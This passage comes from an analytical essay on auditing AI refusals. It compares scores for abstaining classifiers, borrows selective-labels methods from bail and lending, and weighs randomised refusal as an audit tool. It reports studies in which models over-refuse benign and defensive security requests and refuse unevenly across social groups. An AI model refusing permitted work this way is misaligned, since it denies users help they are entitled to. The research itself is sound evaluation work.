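It can settle some narrower comparisons. Condessa and colleagues list three situations in which one rejection rule beats another on the same classifier at any value of ρ. In the first, applied to refusals, two filters on the same model each decline 40,000 of the same million requests, but one leaves 960 harmful answers and the other leaves 1,200. The unfiltered model would have produced the same total for both, so the first filter must have stopped 240 more harmful answers. In the second, both filters leave 960 harmful answers, and the one that declines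 fewer requests is better. In the third, both let through the same number of harmless answers, and the one that declines more is better because all of its extra refusals stopped harmful answers.

An auditor can make all three comparisons without seeing a withheld answer. But the comparisons treat every refusal as equally bad, and they can't show that either filter is better than no filter.

### Two scores that rank the same systems in opposite orders

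Comparing different models is harder, because a good withheld answer can count either for a system or against it. In the counterfactual score ψ that Choe and colleagues use, it counts for the system. In the "classification quality" score θ from Condessa and colleagues, it counts against, since the classifier should have given that answer. Let S be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Then

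ψ = P(R = 0) · E[S | R = 0] + P(R = 1) · E[S | R = 1]

θ = P(R = 0) · E[S | R = 0] + P(R = 1) · (1 − E[S | R = 1])

Choe and colleagues compare the two scores on an invented example with 100 cases, 50 easy and 50 hard. Classifiers A and B both answer all the easy cases correctly. Both abstain 80% of the time on the hard cases, but A's predictions on the hard cases are 80% accurate and B's are only 60% accurate.

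| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases answered correctly | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Hard cases answered correctly | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Withheld predictions that were correct | 32 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Withheld predictions that were wrong | 8 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| Counterfactual score ψ | (50 + 8 + 32)/100 = 0.90 | (50 + 6 + 24)/100 = 0.80 |
| Quality score θ | (50 + 8 + 8)/100 = 0.66 | (50 + 6 + 16)/100 = 0.72 |

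A does better on the first score and B on the second. Someone who may later need the withheld predictions should choose A. Both abstain by the same rule, and B scores higher on θ only because it has more mistakes to withhold, so someone who chose B to have refusals fall on bad predictions would not get better-chosen refusals.

Let S be 1 for a harmless answer. In the harmless world behind the imaginary system's log, ψ is 0.99904 and θ is 0.95904. In the harmful world, where all 40,000 withheld answers would have done harm, ψ is 0.95904 and θ is 0.99904. An auditor who relied on θ alone would therefore give the system a nearly perfect score in the world where the model behind the filter is most dangerous. That is reasonable if the auditor wants to know whether the refusals were justified, but alarming if the auditor wants to know what happens when they fail.

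Neither score avoids the missing data. The term for withheld predictions enters ψ and θ with opposite signs, so it cancels when they are added:

ψ + θ = 2 · P(R = 0) · E[S | R = 0] + P(R = 1)

An auditor can calculate this sum from visible behaviour. It is 1.56 for A and 1.52 for B. Choe and colleagues point out that an estimate of one score therefore gives an estimate of the other. But under deterministic refusal, the auditor knows only the sum. A's 58 correct answers and 40 refusals are consistent with any ψ from 0.58 to 0.98, and θ falls by as much as ψ rises. Condessa and colleagues don't face this problem because they assume the evaluator has the withheld predictions.

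Their paper also defines "nonrejected accuracy", the share of answered cases that the classifier gets right, which is the measure closest to the irrelevance view. A scores 97% and B 93%, and calculating these scores doesn't require the withheld predictions. But a chatbot that answered only greetings would also score very well, because, as Condessa and colleagues note, a classifier can reach 100% either by rejecting only its mistakes or by also rejecting cases it would have got right.

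### The harm of refusing

Refusals are part of the deployed system and can themselves do harm. An audit that counts only the harm done through answers omits the harm done by refusals, even if the auditor cares only about the present deployment.

In automated biology research, for example, a language model may direct a long chain of design and simulation steps. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that a refusal at any step ends the whole process. The study gave 19 models 141 protein-design prompts, arranged in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats the same task with targets at three risk levels: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, but a higher rate did not mean more accurate refusals. Grok 4.20 separated the risk levels best but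 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

Other tests also suggest that high safety scores can hide refusals of benign requests. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more benign ones (rank correlation 0.836). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% on safety but complied with only 78–84% of benign prompts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used 2,390 real examples from a US college network-defense competition. Models refused defensive requests containing security-sensitive keywords 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded requests with the same meaning. They also refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems harder to attack. Models refused more often when told that the user was authorized to do the work.

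These studies use the request to judge whether a refusal was a mistake, because there is no answer to judge. That is safe enough when the request comes from a defender securing a network in a competition. It is less safe for the highest-risk prompts in Weidener and colleagues' set, one of which asks for a protein that binds tightly to a staphylococcal toxin. That prompt is in the highest-risk group because of the toxin's legal classification, but a protein that binds a toxin might be the start of an antidote. Whether the model should refuse depends on what its answer would contain and who would use it, so judging the refusal requires the quantity that, on the irrelevance view, an audit does not need.

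An auditor with access to users can at least follow up with the people who were refused. Kireyev did a limited version of this by estimating how many users give up after a refusal. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that repeating the same refusal word for word in emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations did not remove the risk. Users escalated or stopped responding.

Follow-up supplies only half of what the auditor needs. Write W₁ for how well things go for a user after a refusal, and W₀ for how well they would have gone after an answer. Then

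harm of refusing = E[W₀ − W₁ | R = 1]

Suppose a system refuses to help 100 network defenders, and intruders later break into 30 of their networks. If answering would have cut that to 10, the refusals led to 20 break-ins. If intruders would have broken into all 30 anyway, the refusals led to none. Follow-up can establish that 30 networks were broken into, but not how many would have been if the system had answered. Kireyev could estimate the difference because the same models sometimes answered similar requests. When refusals are deterministic, W₀ is missing for the same reason that H is.

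### Unequal refusal

Unequal refusal is easier to measure, since an auditor only has to count refusals. Bias tests that discard refusals miss it, and including the refusals can make the results worse.

Kashif and colleagues tested this with two sets of prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health histories. The first set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person. The second asked what action to take on matters such as housing assistance and work assignments. Three small open models together gave 360 responses to each set. All 154 confirmed refusals came from Llama 3.1. In the second set, it refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. In the first set, the ratio was 2.15.

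The researchers then ran seven standard bias tests (two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four AI judges) with and without the refusals. On the first set, including the refusals lowered the ratio of North Korean to American bias scores from 2.16 to 1.95 on a word list called Bias-Lexicon. The ratio of responses flagged as biased fell from 2.38 to 2.03 with Llama as the judge and from 4.96 to 3.78 with Mistral. These tests score a polite refusal as mostly free of bias. More of the refusals concerned North Koreans, so including them lowered that group's average bias score more and made the group that Llama refused more often look better treated.

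On the other word list, HurtLex, the ratio rose only because the list contains the word "can", which the software matched in "I can't". The rise disappeared when that entry was removed. Refusals can also be miscounted. The original search pattern missed twenty of Llama's refusals in the second set because they used a curly apostrophe, and leaving them out would have lowered the ratio from 1.76 to 1.15.

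Even a better judge can't detect which group the system refuses more often if it reads one response at a time. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates for each group alongside the bias in the answers. Their evidence of such disparities comes from one small model, and they acknowledge that refusals of prompts about North Korea may be related to sanctions rather than nationality bias. Neither limitation affects their point about the bias tests.

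A higher refusal rate doesn't always mean worse treatment. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, filled 800 templates for hateful or demeaning requests with the names of 41 groups, making 32,800 prompts. They sent these to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the last at two filter settings. On average, the models most often refused requests about Mexicans among the nationalities, transgender men and women among the gender groups, and Jews among the religions. They least often refused requests about Americans, Canadians and the French, about men and women, and about Taoists. The pattern of responses differed significantly between groups in every comparison except gender in GPT-4o.

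In that study the refusals protected the groups they concerned, and the models were readier to insult the others. The resulting harm is in the answers, where the irrelevance view tells auditors to look. (The automated labels were reliable for outright refusals but poor at separating full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer, and the researchers ran the prompts only once.)

Equal refusal rates can also hide unequal treatment. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found in *Silenced Biases* that fairness tests often count a refusal to choose between groups as a fair response. When they suppressed the refusals in ten models, every model family showed biased preferences. If a system refused all such questions, an auditor would find no difference in refusal rates between groups and would have no answers to check for bias.

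## Whether answered cases predict declined ones: evidence from bail and credit

An auditor who uses a slope limit or a danger score to narrow the range of hidden harm assumes that answered requests carry information about declined ones. If a system always declines certain requests, the auditor can't test that assumption with the system's log. Courts and lenders also deny bail and credit without learning what would have happened if they had granted them, but researchers have sometimes observed outcomes in the kinds of cases that courts and lenders normally reject.

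### Selective labels in bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The court learns whether the defendant would come back for their hearing only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A "label" is the outcome used to score a prediction, in this case whether the defendant came back.

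The problem affects anyone who wants to know whether an algorithm would make better bail decisions than judges. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the decision system the algorithm is supposed to improve. Judges also notice things that the file doesn't record, so two defendants who look alike on paper may differ in ways that influenced the decision. The assumption that outcomes are missing at random is therefore as doubtful here as it is for refusals.

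Courts have one advantage over an auditor with a single system's log, because judges vary in strictness and some courts assign cases to them more or less at random. The defendants a lenient judge releases therefore include people a stricter judge would have detained, and their conduct after release is on record.

Lakkaraju and colleagues use this variation in a method called contraction. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 defendants at random. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss their hearing. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 miss theirs. To compare an algorithm with the strict judge, the analyst takes the 900 people the lenient judge released, has the algorithm rank them by risk, and removes the riskiest 200. That leaves 700, the same number the strict judge released. The lenient judge released all 700, so the analyst can count how many missed their hearing. If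 the count is 84, compared with the strict judge's 105, the algorithm did better at the same release rate.

The analyst never has to guess how a detained person would have behaved, though the comparison assumes that the algorithm would also have detained the lenient judge's other 100 defendants. Contraction can only test rules at least as strict as the most lenient judge. An auditor could use the same method to test whether a stricter filter would have removed more of an AI system's harmful answers. The method can't show what a looser filter would let through, because nobody has outcomes for the requests the system declined.

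*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. This simulation goes beyond contraction because the algorithm releases some people whom the judges jailed. The researchers had to estimate those people's outcomes from released defendants with similar records. The result is good evidence that judges rank defendants poorly, but it partly depends on an assumption an auditor would want to test, that jailed defendants would have behaved like the released defendants they resemble on record.

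### What several decision-makers can identify

The two invented judges also give some direct evidence about defendants who are normally detained. The lenient judge released 200 more defendants than the strict one and had 75 more missed hearings. If the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have, then 37.5% of the extra 200 missed their hearings, compared with 15% of those the strict judge released. A prediction based on the strict judge's releases would have understated the extra defendants' rate by a factor of 2.5.

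That calculation covers only the people on whom the judges disagree. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out when such disagreements reveal the outcome rate for everyone, including people whom both judges would detain. Let D be 1 if the judge releases the defendant, Y be 1 if a released defendant misses the hearing, and Z be the judge. For defendants with the same recorded characteristics, their formula is

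rate among all defendants = Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. With two judges the ratio reduces to the sum already done: (0.180 − 0.105) / (0.900 − 0.700) = 0.375.

But 37.5% can't be the rate for all defendants. The lenient judge saw a random 1,000 of them, of whom 180 missed their hearing and 100 stayed in jail. Even if all 100 would have missed theirs if released, the rate would be only 28%. At least one of the formula's conditions must be false in this court.

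Some of those conditions are reasonable for courts. The judges must differ in how readily they release people, and the assignment of cases must be unrelated to anything relevant that the file omits. A judge must affect the recorded outcome only by deciding whether to release the defendant. A demanding form of positivity must also hold, in which every kind of defendant has some chance of release, even kinds that differ only in ways the file doesn't show.

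The example does not meet the condition that, among defendants who look alike on file, the gap between the judges' release rates is unrelated to hidden risk. The strict judge differs from the lenient one mainly over risky defendants, so the extra 200 are riskier than average and the formula wrongly applies their rate to everyone. The condition would hold if the file contained everything that predicts a missed hearing, or if hidden considerations raised or lowered every judge's chance of releasing a person by the same amount. Chen and colleagues say that such restrictions may be too strong in practice.

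Without that condition, they derive a range. Each judge's record gives a worst-case bound, and the true rate must lie inside all of them:

highest share of missed hearings for any judge ≤ rate ≤ lowest share of missed hearings plus detentions for any judge

The lenient judge's record puts the rate of missed hearings between 18% and 28%, and the strict judge's puts it between 10.5% and 40.5%, so the strict judge's record doesn't narrow the range. A third judge who released 850 people, of whom 200 missed their hearing, would raise the bottom of the range to 20%. That judge would have released fewer people than the lenient judge but seen more missed hearings, so they must have released some risky defendants whom the lenient judge would have detained. Another decision-maker helps when they accept cases that the others reject, and how strict or lenient they are overall matters less.

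Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 approved home-loan applications. They simulated ten loan officers, hid the outcomes of the applications these officers declined, and trained classifiers to predict repayment. The classifiers built on ranges did better than those built on the single-number formula, even in simulations where the formula's extra condition held. The researchers suggest that the ratio of covariances may be hard to estimate.

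Economists can also get a single number by modeling the decision and the outcome together. In *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*, Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025) allow unrecorded influences on a judge's decision to be correlated with those on the defendant's conduct, but they assume that both are independent of everything in the defendant's file. For refusals, this would mean assuming that the unrecorded influences on a filter's decisions follow the same pattern for chemistry requests as for cookery requests.

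Comparing judges by their overall strictness can also mislead. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an invented example in which three judges decide whether people are liable for negligence, and each hears 600 negligent and 400 careful defendants. The judge who finds the most people liable, 590 out of 1,000, is also the most accurate, and wrongly finds only 20 careful people liable. The judge who finds the fewest liable, 510, wrongly finds 180 careful people liable. If being found liable doubles a careful person's chance of later negligence from 10% to 20% and has no effect on negligent people, the first judge's careful defendants produce 42 later cases of negligence and the last judge's produce 58. Later negligence is therefore lower under the judges who find more people liable, even though being found liable made no one more careful.

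Weidener and colleagues found in protein-design tests that AI systems can differ in the same way, so an auditor can't assume that a system with a higher refusal rate declines everything a more permissive one does.

### Reject inference in lending

Lenders want to know how likely each applicant is to repay, but they see repayments only from people they lent to. Reject inference means estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so that the lender can train or test its credit-scoring model on all applicants. The crudest method counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Another trains a model on accepted applicants and treats its predictions for the rejected ones as if they were real outcomes. A third gives extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones.

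In *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), Hand and Henley argued that reject inference, which estimates how rejected applicants would have repaid, can't work without outside information. As in the two-world proof, the accepted applicants' records are consistent with any default rate among the rejected. A lender's curve of default risk for rejected applicants can therefore look plausible and still be arbitrarily far from the truth, according to the textbook chapter *Reject Inference and Sample Selection*.

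The chapter includes a simulation of 8,000 applicants in which, surprisingly, accepted applicants default more often than applicants in general with the same recorded characteristics. This happens because the simulated lender accepts people partly on an unrecorded signal that happens to go with default. If the signal had gone with repayment instead, accepted applicants would have defaulted less often. The result undermines one of the milder assumptions available to an AI auditor, that declined requests are on average at least as harmful as similar answered ones. Whether that is true depends on how well the filter's unrecorded signals predict harm, and the auditor can't see those signals.

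Credit bureaus collect repayment records from many lenders, so if one lender rejects an applicant and another accepts them, the bureau's record shows whether they repaid the other lender's loan. But according to the chapter, 10% to 30% of rejected applicants have no such record, and the other lender's loan may have had a different limit or interest rate. A lender can also look for something that affects who gets a loan but not who repays, such as random assignment to loan officers.

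Researchers can rarely check these methods against actual outcomes. Crook and Banasik (2004), in *Does reject inference really improve the performance of application scoring models?*, were among the few with data on both accepted and rejected applicants. Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, cite that study as one of several that found little evidence of any improvement in credit scoring. A correction that uses only the accepted applicants' data can fail to help even when there is a large error to correct, so these results don't show that accepted applicants were a good guide to rejected ones.

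### The Kreditech sample

Kreditech, a German company that made small consumer loans, gave Kozodoi and colleagues 59,593 applications with 2,410 recorded features each. The company had accepted 39,579 in the normal way, rejected 18,047, and granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. This last group provided an unusual check because it included people the company would normally have rejected.

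Among the normally accepted applicants, 39% defaulted, compared with 66% of the unscored group. A lender that applied the 39% rate to the 1,967 unscored loans would have expected about 770 defaults, but about 1,300 occurred.

Selection alone can't explain this gap. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants had received loans and defaulted, the default rate for accepted and rejected applicants together would have been 58%, well below the unscored group's 66%. The unscored applicants must have been riskier than the others, perhaps because they applied at a different time or in a different market, although Kozodoi and colleagues describe them as representative of everyone who applied. The figure of 1.7 therefore reflects both the effect of rejecting people and a difference between the two groups of applicants.

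The researchers also found that performance on accepted applicants was a poor guide to which scoring model was best. They ranked 28 versions of one method twice, by performance on accepted applicants and on the unscored group, and the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated (−0.0009). Labelling every rejected applicant a defaulter shows how this can happen. The table gives the chance that each model assigns a higher risk to a random defaulter than to a random person who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

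| How the model treats rejected applicants | Accepted applicants | Unscored group |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.730 | 0.801 |
| Labels them all defaulters | 0.733 | 0.680 |
| Labels only those it is most confident about, after discarding extreme cases | 0.736 | 0.807 |

Judged on accepted applicants, labelling everyone a defaulter looks like a small improvement. It is a serious mistake in the unscored group. (The difference between the two groups of applicants could account for some of this too.)

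Still, the first row is encouraging for learning from accepted cases. A model trained only on accepted applicants ranked the unscored ones by risk roughly correctly, even though the accepted applicants defaulted much less often. A danger score fitted to answered requests might likewise rank declined requests sensibly and still be badly wrong about how many are harmful. An auditor could use such a score to decide which refusals to investigate first, but not to estimate E[H | R = 1].

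The auditor also cannot apply the factor of 1.7 to an AI system's refusals. In the imaginary system, where 0.1% of answers are harmful, it would imply that 68 of the 40,000 refused requests would have received harmful answers. That estimate would be unreliable because Kreditech rejected nearly a third of its ordinary applicants for loans of the same general type, while an AI filter picks out a few per cent of requests because their subject is dangerous. Rejected borrowers are far more similar to accepted ones than refused questions about nerve agents, for example, are to answered questions about bread.

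Kozodoi and colleagues also propose a check for lenders with no unscored group. It counts how many good and bad accepted borrowers a new model would drop in favour of rejected applicants. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.41 with those from the unscored group. The check assumes that rejected applicants default more often than accepted ones, so lenders can't use it to test whether they do.

### When the outcome happens anyway

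Some rejected cases still produce outcomes that anyone can observe. Kamat (2026), in *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling*, studied an automated system that trades newly launched cryptocurrency tokens and rejects most of those it considers. Unlike a rejected loan application, which leaves no repayment to observe, a rejected token still has a price, which a separate program can record to show what happened to the token.

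Over nearly nine days in April 2026, the system made 2,997 rejections involving 457 tokens. Only 1,455 (48.55%) had later price records that could be matched to both the rejection and the reason for it. The share ranged from 33% to 72% across the system's seven filters. In an October 2026 correction, Kamat reported that the tracker had not followed the schedule described in the paper. It had started after 731 of the rejections, and it kept only one record per token, so a new rejection of the same token ended the follow-up of the previous one. Even when outcomes are public, follow-up can have large gaps that vary by filter.

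Kamat also points out that the price recorded after a rejection isn't quite what a buyer would have faced, because buying the token would have moved the price and the order might not have gone through as planned. For a small order in a busy market, the difference may be slight.

Few of the harms that AI refusals are meant to prevent work like this. The nearest match is a request for advice about something that will happen anyway. If a user asks whether to put their savings into a certain token and the system declines to answer, an auditor can look up the price a month later and work out what the user would have lost by buying. But to estimate the harm the answer would have done, the auditor would also need to know what the system would have advised and whether the user would have followed it.

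When a system declines a request about a weapon or a break-in, an auditor learns much less from what happens afterward. Suppose a system declines to explain how to exploit a software flaw, and attackers exploit it the following week. The auditor learns that the flaw was dangerous and that somebody managed without the system's help, but not how many more attacks the answer would have made possible. Events after the refusal match what would have happened after an answer only if the refusal prevented nothing.

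### When one AI system declines and another answers

AI companies set different refusal policies, so an auditor can treat their systems somewhat like lenient and strict judges. The comparison is easier than in court in one respect, because a defendant goes before only one judge, while an auditor can send the same prompt to every system and doesn't need random assignment. The auditor can often find an answer to a prompt that other systems declined, since at least one of the models Weidener and colleagues tested declined almost nothing.

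The auditor learns only how hazardous the other system's answer is. Chen and colleagues can assume that a judge affects the outcome only through the release decision, because defendants are responsible for their own conduct after release, whichever judge released them. An AI system, however, both decides whether to answer and writes the answer. If system A declines a question and system B answers it with a vague and useless protocol, A might have written the same thing or a working protocol had it answered.

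Suppose an auditor has 1,000 prompts that system A always declines. System B answers 700 of them, and reviewers judge 70 of those answers harmful. System C answers 100 of the remaining 300, and reviewers judge 30 of those harmful. All three systems decline the last 200. The auditor's estimate of how many harmful answers A would have given depends on how the auditor thinks A compares with B and C.

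| Assumption about A's answers to the 800 prompts that B or C answered | Harmful answers A would have given to all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1,000 |
| Each is at least as harmful as the other system's | 100 to 1,000 |
| Each is no more harmful than the other system's | 0 to 300 |
| Each is exactly as harmful as the other system's | 100 to 300 |

If A is the more capable system, the auditor may not be able to justify anything stronger than the second row. That row gives a minimum, but A might have succeeded wherever B and C failed, so the maximum stays at 1,000. Even the minimum isn't certain, because a more capable model may also be better at answering a dangerous question safely. When Anthropic reroutes a declined request, a less capable model writes the answer, so those answers have the same limitation.

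The auditor can compare the systems on requests they all answer. If those answers are about equally hazardous, the last row becomes more plausible. But developers partly base their refusals on what their models can do, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1's wider safety margin. The systems may therefore differ more on subjects that only some of them decline than on subjects they all answer. A weaker system may answer a question because its developer doesn't think the answer would help anyone. In that case, the answers an auditor can collect will tend to understate the hazard of those withheld.

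Measuring counterfactual harm would require live users, who choose which system to use. Someone whom A turns away may try B next, so B's users who ask about a dangerous subject may include unusually many determined people. A website that sent each request to a randomly chosen system would avoid this problem. Without one, an auditor would want records that follow people across companies, as a credit bureau's do, and link a person's refused request at one company to the answer they got from another and to what they did with it, but outside auditors have no such records.

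The comparison does help an auditor assess uplift. If B gives anyone a working answer to a question that A declines, a person whom A refuses can get the answer from B. A's refusal then prevents little harm, no matter how hazardous its answer would have been, unless the extra step deters people or A's answer would have been much better. An auditor can establish this with a few test prompts, without estimating E[H | R = 1].

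### Requests that every system declines

Positivity fails for the 200 prompts that all three systems decline, just as it does for a single system that always declines, and adding a fourth system that also declines them wouldn't fix this. Contraction has a similar limit in bail decisions, since it can't evaluate release rates higher than the most lenient judge's. Refusals may matter most for these prompts, because someone who is turned away has no other AI system to ask.

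One response is to treat the agreement as evidence. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) did this in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* for a child-abuse hotline, where staff decide which calls a social worker should investigate. If staff consistently decide not to investigate a certain kind of call, nobody learns what an investigation would have shown. The researchers estimated where staff would agree, even though only one person had assessed each call. They then trained a model to follow the staff's decisions in those cases and to learn from recorded outcomes in the rest. This made the model significantly more precise on high-risk cases that were missing from the recorded outcomes.

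An auditor could similarly count as harmful every request that all the systems decline. In the example, A's figure would then be 300 if its answers to the other 800 prompts were as harmful as B's and C's. But De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that their method assumes that experts are right when they agree. Experts may also agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and the data alone can't show whether they do. AI companies have many reasons to agree that are unrelated to the content of the answers. They may copy one another's policies, train on similar examples or fear the same bad publicity. When every company blocks a question about a virus, the auditor learns that they all consider it too risky to answer, but still hasn't seen an answer.

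## What randomised refusal would reveal and what it would cost

When every AI system on the market declines a request, only a company that runs one of them can supply the missing answer. Choe and colleagues propose that regulators make companies supply some of these answers. A company would have to give evaluators, such as a government agency or an independent reviewer, a system that reveals its hidden output at least a fraction ε of the times it would otherwise decline. The parties would agree on the value of ε.

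Choe and colleagues see this as a middle ground because the vendor does not have to reveal its whole classifier. They want regulators involved because a vendor could otherwise defeat an audit by abstaining almost every time on the inputs it wants to hide.

The proposal needs adapting for chatbots. An abstaining classifier has already computed the prediction it withholds, but when a filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, the company would have to run the model with the filter off to get an answer. When the model itself declines, there is no hidden answer, and the company and the auditor would have to agree on what counts as one. They might use the text that a version of the model without refusal training would write.

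### Why any share above zero is enough

Suppose the company draws lots after its refusal policy has reached a decision. Keep R = 1 for every request that the policy would decline, whatever the lottery then does, and let V be 1 if the lottery reveals the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The draw ignores the request, the user and the answer, so V is independent of H, and

E[V · H | R = 1] = ε · E[H | R = 1]

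The auditor can measure the left-hand side, because V · H is the graded harm when the lottery reveals an answer and 0 when it doesn't. Dividing by ε gives the average harm of the declined requests. Under deterministic refusal, ε = 0, so both sides are 0 and the equation can't be solved for the average harm.

With randomised refusal, the two worlds in the impossibility proof produce different logs, because every revealed answer is harmless in one world and harmful in the other. An auditor can therefore distinguish the worlds from a single revealed answer.

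The lottery also makes harm missing at random. An output filter may stop the worst answers, and an internal flag may single out risky users, but both act before the draw. The revealed answers are therefore a random sample of everything the policy stopped, even if the auditor knows nothing about how the policy works. (The chance variation in a model's own refusals doesn't guarantee this, and there is least of it where refusals are firmest.)

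If the lottery reveals m answers, the auditor can simply average their harm:

estimate of E[H | R = 1] = (total harm of the revealed answers) / m

variance ≈ σ² / m

Here σ² is the variance of harm across the declined requests. If the system declines N requests, m is about εN, so halving ε doubles the variance of the estimate. When harm is a yes-or-no score with rate p, σ² is p(1 − p).

The doubly robust estimator can be more precise than this average. The company sets ε, so the auditor knows the exact chance of seeing each answer, and the estimator is unbiased even if the model of harm is poor. A good model reduces the variance. If a danger score accounts for half the variation in harm among declined requests, the interval shrinks by about 30%.

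Choe and colleagues also describe a confidence sequence, a running interval that stays valid however often the auditor checks it. Ordinary intervals exclude the true value too often when someone keeps checking and stops once the result looks favourable. With a confidence sequence, the auditor could end the lottery as soon as the result was clear, which is useful if the revealed answers might hurt someone.

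### Answering the user or showing the auditor

The lottery can give the answer to the user (*randomised refusal*) or only to the auditor, while the user still gets a refusal (*randomised disclosure*). Choe and colleagues propose a form of disclosure, since the vendor reveals its outputs to evaluators.

Disclosure lets an auditor measure hazard but not counterfactual harm, because nobody who asked the question receives the answer. Randomised refusal could in principle let the auditor measure counterfactual harm, because some users get an answer they would not otherwise have had, and the auditor can compare what happens next with what happens after a refusal.

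A lending experiment shows how much this kind of comparison can reveal. Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African lender that rejected half of its new applicants. Loan officers sorted the rejected applicants into marginal and "egregiously uncreditworthy" cases. The computer then randomly selected some of the marginal applicants for officers to approve. The lender didn't tell applicants that chance had played a part.

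An independent firm surveyed the marginal applicants six to twelve months later. Those the computer had selected were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry, though they also reported more depression and stress. This comparison directly estimates the harm of refusing marginal applicants, E[W₀ − W₁ | R = 1] in the earlier notation. The experiment provides no evidence about the egregious cases, because the lottery did not include them.

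The officers approved only 53% of the loans that the computer had marked for approval, because their pay gave them reasons to avoid risk. Karlan and Zinman therefore suggest roughly doubling the average effects to estimate a loan's effect on someone who received one. An AI company could face a similar shortfall, because the model may still decline a request when the lottery switches off a filter.

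The harms that refusals are meant to prevent are much rarer and harder to trace than job losses or hunger, which are common enough to show up in a survey. Suppose randomised refusal gives users 40 harmful answers, and one recipient in 100 goes on to hurt someone. The expected number of victims is 0.4, and there is a 67% chance that there are none. The auditor would learn a good deal about hazard, but disclosure would have shown that anyway. Even with perfect follow-up of every user, the auditor would learn very little about actual harm.

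### How many answers an auditor would need

In the imaginary system, a lottery with ε = 1% reveals 400 of the 40,000 declined requests. Suppose reviewers judge 40 of those answers harmful. The estimated rate is 10%, and the 95% interval is

10% ± 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 10% ± 2.9 percentage points

Between about 2,800 and 5,200 of the withheld answers would therefore have been harmful. If the system had answered all million requests, it would have given between about 3,800 and 6,100 harmful answers, compared with worst-case bounds of 960 and 40,960.

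This estimate is precise enough to answer some questions that can't be answered from the ordinary log. If a refusal does a hundredth as much harm as a harmful answer, refusing breaks even at 1%, and the bottom of the interval, 7.1%, is well above that.

Randomised refusal gives users about 40 harmful answers on top of the 960 that the system already gives. It also gives 360 answers to people whom the system would have refused for no good reason. Under disclosure, users receive none of these 400 answers.

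The table shows how the results change with ε. The last column applies only to randomised refusal.

| Share revealed (ε) | Answers revealed | Margin of error if 10% are harmful | Upper limit if none is harmful | Harmful answers delivered if 10% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40 | ±9.3 points | 7.2% | 4 |
| 1% | 400 | ±2.9 points | 0.75% | 40 |
| 10% | 4,000 | ±0.9 points | 0.075% | 400 |

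The fourth column matters most to a company that believes its filter stops little real danger, or to an auditor who hopes that is true. Finding no harmful answers among 400 doesn't prove there are none among 40,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of drawing 400 harmless answers is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%. Up to 300 of the 40,000 declined requests could therefore still have had harmful answers. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on p after m harmless cases is 3/m.

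To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an auditor would need about 30,000 revealed answers, all of them harmless. At ε = 1%, that takes 3 million refusals, or 75 times the traffic in the example. Even then, the result could easily be inconclusive. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, half the target, the chance of all 30,000 answers being harmless would be only 22%. The reviewers would also have to be extremely accurate, since one false alarm per 1,000 harmless answers would produce 30 apparent harms.

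An overall rate can also hide a small group whose rate is very different. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) studies systems that learn only from the people they accept, and so may keep rejecting a group forever without finding out whether they should. The paper recommends random acceptance as one remedy but notes that it can be slow. If the group makes up 1% of all rejections, the system has to accept 100 rejected people at random, on average, to see one member of it. The 400 revealed answers in the example would include about four from such a group.

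### What lotteries have shown about rejected cases

Outside lending, the most direct test of a random override comes from robotics. *DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a robot's planner relies on a learned model to predict things the robot can't yet see, such as whether the space ahead is free. A gate estimates from past results how likely each prediction is to be right. If the estimate is below a threshold, the gate refuses to let the planner use the prediction, and the robot does something safer, such as taking a closer look.

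To find out whether the refused predictions really were worse, the researchers had a simulated robot act on a random share of them, either 20% or 50%. The simulation was a two-dimensional navigation task, which they ran with ten random seeds. A prediction failed if the robot's later observations contradicted it. These are the results when the share was 20%:

| Environment | Gate threshold | Failure rate of refused predictions | Failure rate of allowed predictions |
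|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.6 | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| Normal | 0.7 | 34.1% | 18.8% |
| Partly degraded | 0.6 | 71.9% | 20.3% |
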